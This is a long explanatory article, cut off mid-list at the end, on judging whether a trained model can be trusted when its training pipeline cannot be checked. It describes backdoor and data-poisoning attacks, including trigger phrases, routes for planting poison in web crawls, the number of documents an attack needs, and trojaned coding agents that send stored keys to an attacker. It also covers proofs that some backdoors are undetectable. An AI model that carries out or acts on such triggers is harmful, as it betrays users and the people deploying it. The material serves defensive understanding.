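# Deciding whether to trust a trained model when its training data cannot be verified

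## What a trained model inherits from its training pipeline

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer has adjusted in many small steps until the model does a task well on a set of examples. Its behaviour comes from those examples, the code that processes them and the training runs, rather than from written rules. Most people who use a model had little or no control over how it was trained. Someone who did have control could have planted a hidden behaviour, which users receive along with everything useful the model learned. Machine-learning security researchers have studied planted behaviour in neural networks since 2017.

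The *training pipeline* is everything that produces a model: the data and its labels, the code, the random numbers, the starting weights, the training runs, and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples).

### From collected data to delivered weights

A large language model's training pipeline is long, and *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents one in unusual detail. The team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, built six models, the largest with about 375 billion weights. In pre-training, that model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Mid-training added about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. The team then trained five versions by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and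 training favours the successful ones. They merged the five sets of weights into one, fine-tuned the result on demonstrations, and produced compressed builds for smaller machines. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so an early flaw reaches the user unless later training removes it.

Even the people who run a pipeline do not check everything that goes into it. Other models generated about 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens behind *K2-Horizon*, and the team left most of this synthetic text unverified. They did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the generated code. They reason that the model learns from a document one token at a time, so a wrong sum makes one token wrong and leaves the tokens around it correct. This argument is fair for scattered, honest mistakes but weaker for mistakes that someone has deliberately made consistent with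 each other.

A model's weights also depend on choices engineers make during training. When the measured error jumped during pre-training of the largest model, engineers rewound the run to an earlier saved state, choosing each time how far to go back. They did this 40 times. To reproduce the model exactly, an outsider would need a record of those choices as well as the training text.

The K2 Team published its data, code and logs, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Olmo 3* for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Most developers of *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, publish much less. *K2-Horizon* notes that they rarely release the data and decisions behind these models. Even full publication is of limited help to a user, because the data are too large to read and the training is too expensive for most users to repeat. The pre-training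 mix for Olmo 3 holds about 6 trillion tokens, which would take one person more than 30,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a pause. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, at a cost of $2.75 million.

### Poisoning, trojans and triggers

*Poisoning* means adding chosen examples to training data to make the trained model misbehave. The crudest kind makes the model worse at its job overall, which its owner is likely to notice. A *trojan*, often called a "backdoor", is planted behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. The *trigger* is the input feature that sets it off, such as a phrase, a patch in an image or a topic, and the *target behaviour* is what the model then does. A *clean model* is one without a planted trojan.

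In the standard early example, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the researchers started with a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They added altered copies to a public set of 8,612 images of American signs. Each altered copy showed a stop sign with a yellow square on it, about the size of a Post-it note, and was labelled "speed limit". They trained the network on this data without changing its design. It classified ordinary signs about as well as a network trained without the altered copies, with an average accuracy of 89.3% against 90.0%, but it classified stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits 90.3% of the time. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

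That 90.3% is the network's *attack success rate*, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the target behaviour. Researchers report it with clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, because an attacker wants both to be high.

Language models can carry trojans in the same way. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that learned to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. The trained model still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, but when the phrase comes before the question, it agrees with the user's wrong answer nearly every time.

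Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this structure as a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output, *θ* the weights and *T* the trigger. The expression on the left is the probability of each possible output for a given input. If the input contains the trigger, outputs follow the target distribution *pᵗ*; otherwise they follow the baseline distribution *pᵇ*. In the traffic sign example, when the picture shows a stop sign, *pᵇ* puts most of its probability on "stop" and *pᵗ* on "speed limit". The target can be a single fixed sentence or a broad category of output, such as computer code with security holes. The same set of weights produces both behaviours, so there is no separate component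 that a user could find and delete. The strict division between the two cases is an idealisation, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often set off the behaviour too.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends the formula to agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps. In an agent, the trigger need not be a string of text. It is a test applied jointly to the user's input, the surroundings (such as retrieved documents or tool descriptions), the stored memory, and the software that runs the model. An attacker can also produce the same conditional behaviour by corrupting the memory or the software without changing the weights, in which case showing that the weights are sound would not make the system any safer.

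Attackers usually plant a trojan in a model's weights by poisoning its training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, also lists direct changes to the weights and malicious changes to the network's architecture. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a well-meaning developer can pick up somebody else's poisoned examples by accident, so poisoned data does not imply a malicious supplier.

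### Why a good test score is weak evidence

Most people judge a model by how well it performs on examples held back from training. In the *BadNets* scenario, the user accepts the network if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. The attacker knows that such a threshold exists and trains the network to meet it.

A little arithmetic shows why passing is easy. Suppose a share *q* of the test inputs contains the trigger, and the model's accuracy is *a*₀ on inputs without it and *a*₁ on inputs with it. The measured accuracy is then

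$$
a = (1-q)\,a_0 + q\,a_1 .
$$

An ordinary set of photographs has no stop signs with yellow squares on them, so *q* is zero, *a*₁ drops out, and the score does not measure the target behaviour. Even if one photograph in 10,000 had the square and the network got them all wrong, the score would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. An attacker therefore has good reason to choose a rare trigger. According to TrojAI's *Introduction*, a useful trigger seldom occurs in normal operation, and the attacker can either produce it at will or predict when it will appear.

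In the traffic-sign experiment, the trojan slightly changed ordinary performance. The trojaned network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 82.9%, against 88.3% for the network without the trojan, while its accuracy on warning signs was somewhat higher. Gu and colleagues could see these differences because they had trained both networks. A user normally has no trojan-free network for comparison, and would probably take a five-point weakness on one kind of sign for an ordinary flaw.

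A high score shows that the model works on inputs like those in the test. It is evidence about *pᵇ*, and users need that evidence whether or not they fear an attack.

### Four positions a user can be in

How much of the pipeline a user can check depends on how they got the model. *White-box access* lets them read the weights, while *black-box access* only lets them send queries and see the answers.

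| Position | What the user controls | What the user can inspect | What the user takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains in-house on data that others collected | Code, random numbers, training runs, filtering of the data | Weights, saved states, any sample of the data | Whoever wrote, labelled or hosted the data |
| Commissions the training | The specification and the acceptance test; sometimes the data | The delivered weights and test results | What the trainer actually did |
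| Downloads weights and adapts them | Its own fine-tuning data and runs | The weights, before and after fine-tuning | Everything that happened before the download |
| Calls a hosted model | Its own inputs, and the use it makes of outputs | Outputs only | The whole pipeline, and which model is answering |

Training a model in-house is the strongest position and rules out a dishonest contractor, but the trainer still cannot vouch for all of the data. Reese and colleagues point out that modern systems need so much data that nobody can validate every sample, and some samples come from strangers on the open internet.

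A user who commissions training may supply good data and still get a trojaned model back. In the *BadNets* threat model, the trainer can add examples, change the training settings or set the weights by hand, as long as the delivered network has the agreed architecture and meets the agreed accuracy. Checking the user's own copy of the data would not reveal any of these changes.

A trojan can survive when a user adapts a downloaded model to a new task. Gu and colleagues tested this with another of their trojaned American networks, which misclassified signs of every kind when they carried the yellow square. They retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, while a network adapted in the same way from a clean original scored 72.7%. With the yellow square in the picture, the first fell to 61.6% and the second only to 70.2%.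 The trojan was much weaker than before the retraining, when the network had classified only 1.3% of signs with the square correctly. Still, a user who chose between the two adapted networks by their accuracy on clean signs would have picked the trojaned one. Someone could also alter a model's weights in storage at the vendor or on their way to the user, as TrojAI notes.

Users of hosted models have the least evidence to judge by. Several methods of looking for trojans need the model's files, including a scanner Microsoft announced in February 2026, which the company says does not work on models available only through an interface. These users depend on the provider to run such checks and report the results honestly.

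### Malware in a file and a trojan in the weights

People who download models also face an older danger that is easy to confuse with a trojan in the weights. Some model file formats can carry program code, so an attacker can put ordinary malware in the file. The malware can run as soon as the user loads the model, and it may steal data or take over the machine. A trojan in the weights, as Microsoft describes it, is a conditional instruction that the model has learned, so the attacker does not need to hide any code in the file. The software multiplies and adds the weights just as it would for a clean model, and for most inputs the results are what the user wanted.

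Malware in model files is a widespread and reasonably well understood problem. Pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, stores a model as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of models, warns in *Pickle Scanning* that loading such a file can execute arbitrary code. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle-based models in 9.3% of them. They also built a scanner for these files, which in a benchmark test caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones.

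Users can avoid most of this danger by choosing a file format that cannot contain code. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page describes one that holds only numerical data and a simple header, so loading the file cannot run a program. The format does not protect against harmful behavior encoded in the model's weights. If someone saved the trojaned traffic-sign network as a Safetensors file, it would load safely, pass any malware scan and still classify stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs.

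The two dangers also differ in how often they have been found. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in the wild, but they reported that attackers were already using malicious code in public model files. The lack of known triggers is a reason not to treat every downloaded model as probably trojaned. However, it is weaker evidence than a lack of known malware would be, because users have nothing to report until someone presents a trojan's trigger.

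### What the user has to decide

A user deciding whether to trust a trained model needs to know whether some trigger *T* switches its behaviour to a target that somebody else chose. Knowing whether the training data was clean would not settle this, because a trainer can install such a trojan without touching the user's data, and poisoned examples do not always produce a working one. The user knows neither *T* nor the target, and cannot try every possible input. According to work that Khilar reviews, for some kinds of network an attacker can build a trojan that no efficient examination of the weights will reveal.

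Certainty is therefore the wrong standard. A user can still gather evidence from the model's origin, its behavior in tests and the results of a *scanner*, a tool that examines a finished model for signs of a trojan. The strength of each piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is with a clean model than with a trojaned one, or the reverse. A user could accept a trojaned model or reject a clean one, and the consequences of either mistake are very different for a system that sorts holiday photographs and one that steers a car. A user who cannot check the data has to judge what they can conclude about the model from the available evidence, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

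## Where an outsider can corrupt the pipeline, and how little it takes

Developers use material from outsiders at several stages of the training pipeline. The table lists these stages in order. A *checkpoint* is a saved set of weights, and an *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves.

| Entry point | Who can reach it | How a user might notice |
|---|---|---|
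| Web data | Anyone who can publish, edit or comment on a page that crawlers copy | Searching the text for something specific, if the developer has published it |
| Bought or crowdsourced labels | The workers who write the labels and the firms that employ them | Having other people label a sample again |
| Preference data | The people who rate a model's answers | Rating a sample again, if the developer releases the ratings |
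| Fine-tuning sets | Contributors to open datasets, contractors, whoever hosts the files | Reading the set, if it is small |
| Third-party checkpoints and adapters | Whoever trained, altered or re-uploaded them | Rarely from ordinary use; sometimes with a scanner |
| Direct weight edits | Anyone who can change the file before the user gets it | Comparing the file with the original developer's copy |
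| Architecture | Whoever writes the code that defines the network | Comparing the design with the published one |

A dishonest employee of the developer has further options, such as tampering with the random numbers, but most of the people listed in the table need no inside access.

Researchers and security companies produced the evidence on how well these attacks work by running simulations or attacking models they had trained or altered themselves. None of it comes from a real attack, though Reese and colleagues call the threat real and regard trojans as a national security concern.

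### Text from the public web

Most of a language model's pre-training text comes from crawls, in which software copies web pages automatically. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways an outsider could corrupt training data. Some datasets list web addresses without storing the content, so an attacker can buy a listed address and change what is there. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a regular schedule, so an attacker who edits articles just before the copying starts can get the edits into the copy, even if volunteers soon undo them.

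They conservatively estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) calculates that an attacker could therefore have corrupted up to 0.27% of OLMo's training data through Wikipedia alone.

Most pre-training text comes from ordinary websites, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined whether an attacker could reach it through comment sections. A planted comment has to get past three obstacles. The page must have a comment section, the comment must survive when software reduces the page to plain text, and the page must pass the developer's quality filters. The researchers took stored pages from Common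 Crawl, a free archive of the web, replaced real comments with their own text, and ran the pages through public filtering tools. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. About 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product of the three:

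$$
0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013
$$

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues estimate 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but an attacker can't use them for this because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

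The true chance is probably lower than 0.13%. The calculation treats every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, although moderators and spam filters would stop some comments. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

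### How many documents a trojan needs

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, which made large models look safe. At 0.1%, an attacker would need a billion tokens of poison for every trillion tokens of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share or on the absolute number of poisoned samples.

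Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models read 260 billion tokens. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, and ran every combination three times. The poisoned documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

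The team compared the *perplexity* of the model's output, which rises as text becomes less predictable, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not noticeably weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the effect of the extra clean text.

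The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the usual training data for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% of the data for a 13-billion-weight model.

The team also resumed training a public model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German when it met the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they continued training on clean text only, the behaviour slowly faded. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had only three cases to compare and did not claim to know why.

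The trojans in these experiments produced gibberish, which is about the simplest thing a trojan can do, and more complex behaviour may need more examples. The largest model was also far smaller than today's frontier models, so it would be an extrapolation to assume that the number of documents needed stays constant at that scale.

### Why reading a random sample would miss the poison

Suppose a developer has the whole training set and an inspector who recognises a poisoned document on sight. If the clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the 260 billion tokens make up about 155 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. That is one in 620,000. If the inspector reads *n* documents at random, the chance of missing all the poison is

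$$
P(\text{miss}) = \left(1 - \frac{250}{155{,}000{,}000}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-n/620{,}000}.
$$

An inspector who reads 10,000 documents chosen at random still has a 98.4% chance of finding no poisoned ones. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspector would need to read about 1.9 million. At five minutes each, that would take nearly 80 years of full-time work.

Finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents with 95% probability requires reading a random sample of about 1.2% of the collection, whatever its size. The number of documents to read therefore grows with the training set, while the attacker's work stays about the same.

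Software can check every document, which is a better defence than checking a sample. Zhang and colleagues think a filter for unpredictable text might catch gibberish but would probably miss poison written in fluent English. An attacker who expects an imperfect filter can also plant more documents to make up for it. If the filter removed 60% of the 250 documents, 100 would remain, too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the attacker planted 625, 250 would remain.

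### Whether the poison survives later training

After pre-training, developers fine-tune a language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison from pre-training survives this. They trained models of up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. They tried four target behaviours:

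- producing gibberish after a trigger
- repeating the user's confidential prompt after a trigger
- obeying harmful requests after a trigger
- favouring one product or false fact over another, with no trigger at all

All of these survived except obedience to harmful requests. Gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the training data was poison.

Souly and colleagues reported that the trojans they planted during pre-training did not survive fine-tuning. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) had described trojans that survived safety training, but its researchers planted them after pre-training.

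The strongest evidence that a backdoor can survive later clean training is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then put the models through three stages of clean training to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a folder name that would occur naturally on the target organisation's machines. The other was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it.

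In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the folder name triggered the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts and the rare string did so on 10.5%. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any try produced the command. This measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it makes the trojan look more reliable than it is, because 92.7% over 32 tries is compatible with a success rate of only about 8% per try.

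Ordinary tests did not reveal the trojan. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. The most effective poisoned documents read like routine technical writing, so a filter that looks for imitation conversations would not catch them.

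However, the attack needed far more than 250 documents to produce a working trojan in a finished assistant. A share of 0.1% came to roughly half a million documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Graf and colleagues estimate that each attempt to place a document has a 0.13% chance of success. At that rate, placing 2,500 documents would take about 1.9 million web pages, and placing half a million would take nearly 400 million, though an attacker might have other routes.

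It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of the folder-name trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained models to favour one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, their 65-million-weight model kept about 40% of the bias and their 709-million-weight model kept less than 15%. The results may conflict because a general bias behaves differently from a reaction to a trigger. All of these models are small by current standards, and neither team added the mid-training stage that many developers now use.

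### Labels, ratings and fine-tuning examples

The later stages use less data, and fewer people can access it. Developers often buy labels for images and text from contractors or online workers. A dishonest worker could mislabel every image with a chosen feature, much as Gu and colleagues labelled stop signs with yellow squares as speed-limit signs. Labellers usually cannot alter the images, so they would have to choose a trigger that some images already contain.

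Checking a sample works better here than it does for web text. If 100 of 10,000 labels are wrong, a second person who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But honest workers make mistakes too, so the checker would need to notice that the errors have something in common.

To produce preference data, raters compare a model's answers and choose the better one. Developers then train the model to give the kind of answer raters prefer, so a rater could reward bad behaviour whenever a trigger is present. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Rando and Tramèr planted a trojan this way. Users of the finished model rarely see the ratings. Zhang and colleagues consider data from the later training stages harder to attack than web text because developers often check it by hand. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often collect fine-tuning data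 and that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors, though researchers have studied this possibility less.

Some fine-tuning datasets are open to contributions from anyone. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an attacker who contributes poisoned examples to an open-source dataset that developers trust. Developers also train agents on recordings of other agents using live websites, and someone who controls one of those sites can influence what is recorded.

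Souly and colleagues also found that, in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. The same pattern held for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Users who fine-tune a model on data from several sources therefore cannot rely on adding more good data to protect them from a bad source. If they have only a few thousand examples, though, they can read them all.

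### Altered checkpoints and adapters

An attacker who can offer people a finished model does not need to influence anyone else's training. Many users download altered versions of models, and one popular kind is the "abliterated" model, which has had its ability to refuse requests removed. In *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026, the security testing company ProjectDiscovery describes planting a trojan in an open-weight model with 7 billion weights and running it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger appeared, the model sent the project's stored passwords and keys to an outside server in 50 of 50 tests. It also handled 50 of 50 ordinary tasks correctly.

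The whole project cost less than $50. The training set had 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned. In an easier task with a smaller model, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 produced success rates of 75% to 98% over three runs.

Others have reported similarly low costs. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a security researcher poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as Katie Paxton-Fear of Manchester Metropolitan University and the security company Semgrep. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a very small model that tries to steal passwords when the user asks it to summarise the day's meetings. This evidence is weaker because the company reports no success rates, but it shows that a trigger can be something a user would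 type anyway.

Coding agents make these attacks more serious because they can run commands and open files. A trojan that can make a chatbot produce harmful text can make an agent steal data directly. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (November 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can each lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. A company that does its own fine-tuning is therefore exposed through both the model it starts from and the examples it adds.

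Adapters carry the same risk, though their files are smaller. Even if a user has checked the base model, adding a stranger's adapter creates a combination that nobody has checked. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting trojans in models with LoRA adapters, a common type, before deployment.

The reported costs cover only making a trojaned model. An attacker would also have to persuade people to download it and give it access to something valuable. Even so, making one is cheap enough that users should not rule out an attack because of its cost. Trusting the original developer is not enough either. A user who worries about where a model was first trained, as some governments do about Chinese models, also has to ask who has altered it since.

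### Edits to the weights and the architecture

An attacker can also plant a trojan without any training. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents edited the weights of vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The agents designed a trigger that people cannot see in the image. The trojans worked 93% to 100% of the time in models that screen images for forbidden content, and 78% to 100% of the time in models that read text from images. Accuracy on ordinary images remained high. The edits changed fewer than 0.03% of the weights, and the agents' work cost less than $30.

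Checking the training data would not reveal such an attack, but comparing the file with the original developer's copy would show that it had changed. The comparison is decisive if the two files should be identical, but much less useful for a fine-tuned version, whose weights are supposed to differ. *TrojanMaxxing* also shows that AI agents can use the same editing techniques to look for trojans in a model's weights.

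The last entry point is the network's architecture, the design that determines how the weights are combined with the input. Someone who writes the network's code could add a path that responds to a trigger. Retraining would change the weights but leave the path in place. But this code is much shorter than the list of weights, and a programmer can read it. Users can avoid the problem by building the network from a trusted copy of the published code and loading only the weights from the download. They lose this protection if they run code that the uploader supplies.

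## Why testing and inspection cannot prove a model clean

Testing a finished model on many inputs or, with white-box access, studying its weights can expose a trojan but cannot prove that the model has none. Researchers have proved this limit mathematically for some kinds of model, and most of the proofs assume that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as they seem.

### What a perfect test record shows

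Suppose a user draws *n* test inputs at random from the kind the model will meet in use, and the model misbehaves on none of them. If it misbehaves on a share *p* of all such inputs, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible:

$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.
$$

After 10,000 random tests without a failure, the user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. This bound is useful for ordinary faults, which appear in use about as often as they do in random tests, but it is of little use against an attacker who knows the trigger. The attacker can supply the trigger at will, so a model that almost never fails on other inputs could still fail on every input the attacker sends.

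Random tests are very unlikely to contain a specific trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)⁵ = 10²⁵ possible strings of five tokens. Testing all of them at a million per second would take more than 300 billion years.

Attackers may prefer natural triggers, such as a folder name, so trying likely triggers works better than trying random strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that fragments of a trigger often work also shrinks the search, and software with access to the model's weights can use them to guide it. But a trigger can be a topic or a writing style, which no list of strings will cover. Even a correct guess may need many tries. The folder-name trigger in Hu and colleagues' largest model may have worked on only about 8% of single tries. At that rate, a user who guessed the name would need about 36 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the malicious command.

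### A loan classifier with a secret key

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether any test could rule out a trojan. They imagine a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on applications it withheld from Snoogle and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised.

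But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it work out a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, that makes the classifier approve the loan. It sells this service to applicants. Each application needs its own change, so there is no fixed phrase or number that the bank could find by chance and block.

To define what the bank is up against, Goldwasser and colleagues compare an honest training procedure, which produces a model *h*, with a dishonest one, which produces a trojaned model *h̃* and a key. An inspector is any program *A* that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a trojan. The trojan is *undetectable* if every efficient inspector satisfies

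$$
\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\bigr| \le \varepsilon ,
$$

where *ε* is negligible. "Efficient" means that the inspector's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that *ε* shrinks faster than any such power grows, so a trainer can make it tiny by using a somewhat longer key.

The probability for *h̃* is the inspector's *detection rate*, the share of trojaned models that it flags. The probability for *h* is its *false positive rate*, the share of clean models that it flags. If a trojan is undetectable, no efficient inspector flags trojaned models noticeably more often than clean ones, so the bank learns almost nothing from using one. Such a trojan must also leave the model's accuracy intact, because otherwise an inspector could find it by measuring accuracy.

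A trojan is *black-box undetectable* if it defeats every efficient inspector that can only send queries and read the answers. It is *white-box undetectable* if it also defeats every efficient inspector that has the complete description of the network, including every weight.

### Locking a trojan with a digital signature

A digital signature is a code that proves who wrote a message. The signer makes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key.

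Goldwasser and colleagues show how a dishonest trainer could use signatures to plant a trojan in any classifier. The trainer adds a component that checks whether the input contains a message with a valid signature. If it does, the component overrides the classifier with the answer specified in the message. Otherwise the classifier answers as before. In the bank's case, Snoogle could spread the signature across inconspicuous details of an application.

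A user who can only query this model will see nothing odd unless they submit a valid signature, which they would have to forge. This is true for any testing strategy, even one that chooses each query based on earlier answers. The proof assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures depend on the same assumption. Catching a few cheats would not help the bank much either, because it could not learn from their doctored applications how to make new ones.

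Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from a reader with white-box access to the network, and they accept that such a reader may find it. They suggest that a trainer could make the check look more like ordinary layers, but they have not proved that this would fool an inspector. They did prove that even a reader who has the whole network cannot feasibly produce an input that sets off the trojan.

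The signature result therefore matters most to users of hosted models, who never see the network. It is stated for classifiers, but the idea does not depend on the output being a single label. A dishonest provider could run the check in ordinary software alongside the model instead of building it into the network.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered a user who trains the delivered network further to try to disrupt a trojan. They proved that a trainer can rewrite any network, at a similar size, so that it computes the same function but does not change under further training by the standard method. A trainer can therefore block this defense in principle, but in practice a user who fine-tuned such a network would notice that it had learned nothing.

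### Tampering with nothing but the random numbers

A white-box undetectable trojan is much harder to build, because every weight has to look as if honest training had produced it. Goldwasser and colleagues managed this for a method called *random Fourier features*, which Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht introduced in 2007. The method uses a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the weights that combine the hidden layer's outputs:

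$$
h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr)\right)
$$

Here *x* is the input, each *gᵢ* is a list of random numbers, each *bᵢ* is a random shift, and the *wᵢ* are the trained weights. The function sgn gives +1 or −1, which could stand for "approve" and "refuse".

The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and code but draws the *gᵢ* from a slightly different source, so that they look random but have a hidden relationship with a secret key. Adding the key to any input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the cosine's sign. The sum then changes sign too, and the model's decision changes from "refuse" to "approve".

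To find this trojan, an inspector has to tell the tampered numbers from ordinary ones. Plotted as points, ordinary random numbers form a round cloud, while the tampered ones lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along a secret direction. Someone who knew the direction could easily see the layers. Telling the two apart without it, in many dimensions, is a problem called *continuous learning with errors*. Researchers have proved that an efficient solution would also efficiently solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. Post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, relies on lattice problems being hard.

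Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar trojan for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. Its secrecy depends on the difficulty of *sparse PCA*, the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly too much along an unknown direction that involves only a few of the variables.

Even if the bank supplied the data itself and obtained proof that Snoogle had run the agreed program on them, it could still receive a trojaned model unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

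In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), from a US government cybersecurity laboratory and Old Dominion University, built the trojan to find out how hard it is to make. They used only free, general-purpose numerical software, which shows that an attacker would not need specialised cryptographic tools. They also ran statistical tests on the weights and outputs and found no difference between trojaned and clean networks. The failure of some standard tests is weak evidence that every test would fail, and they did not try to reproduce the argument from lattices.

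The trainer activates this trojan by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting the original from the changed version. The signature version doesn't have this practical weakness.

### A trojan that unlimited computing power cannot find

All of these guarantees would fail against an inspector with enough computing power to break the cryptography. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that condition in July 2026. Their trojan stays hidden, up to a small error, from an inspector who has every weight and can compute for as long as they like. It also works in networks with many layers, provided that they meet three constraints:

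- The first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses *n* inputs into a smaller number, *m*, and training never changes it.
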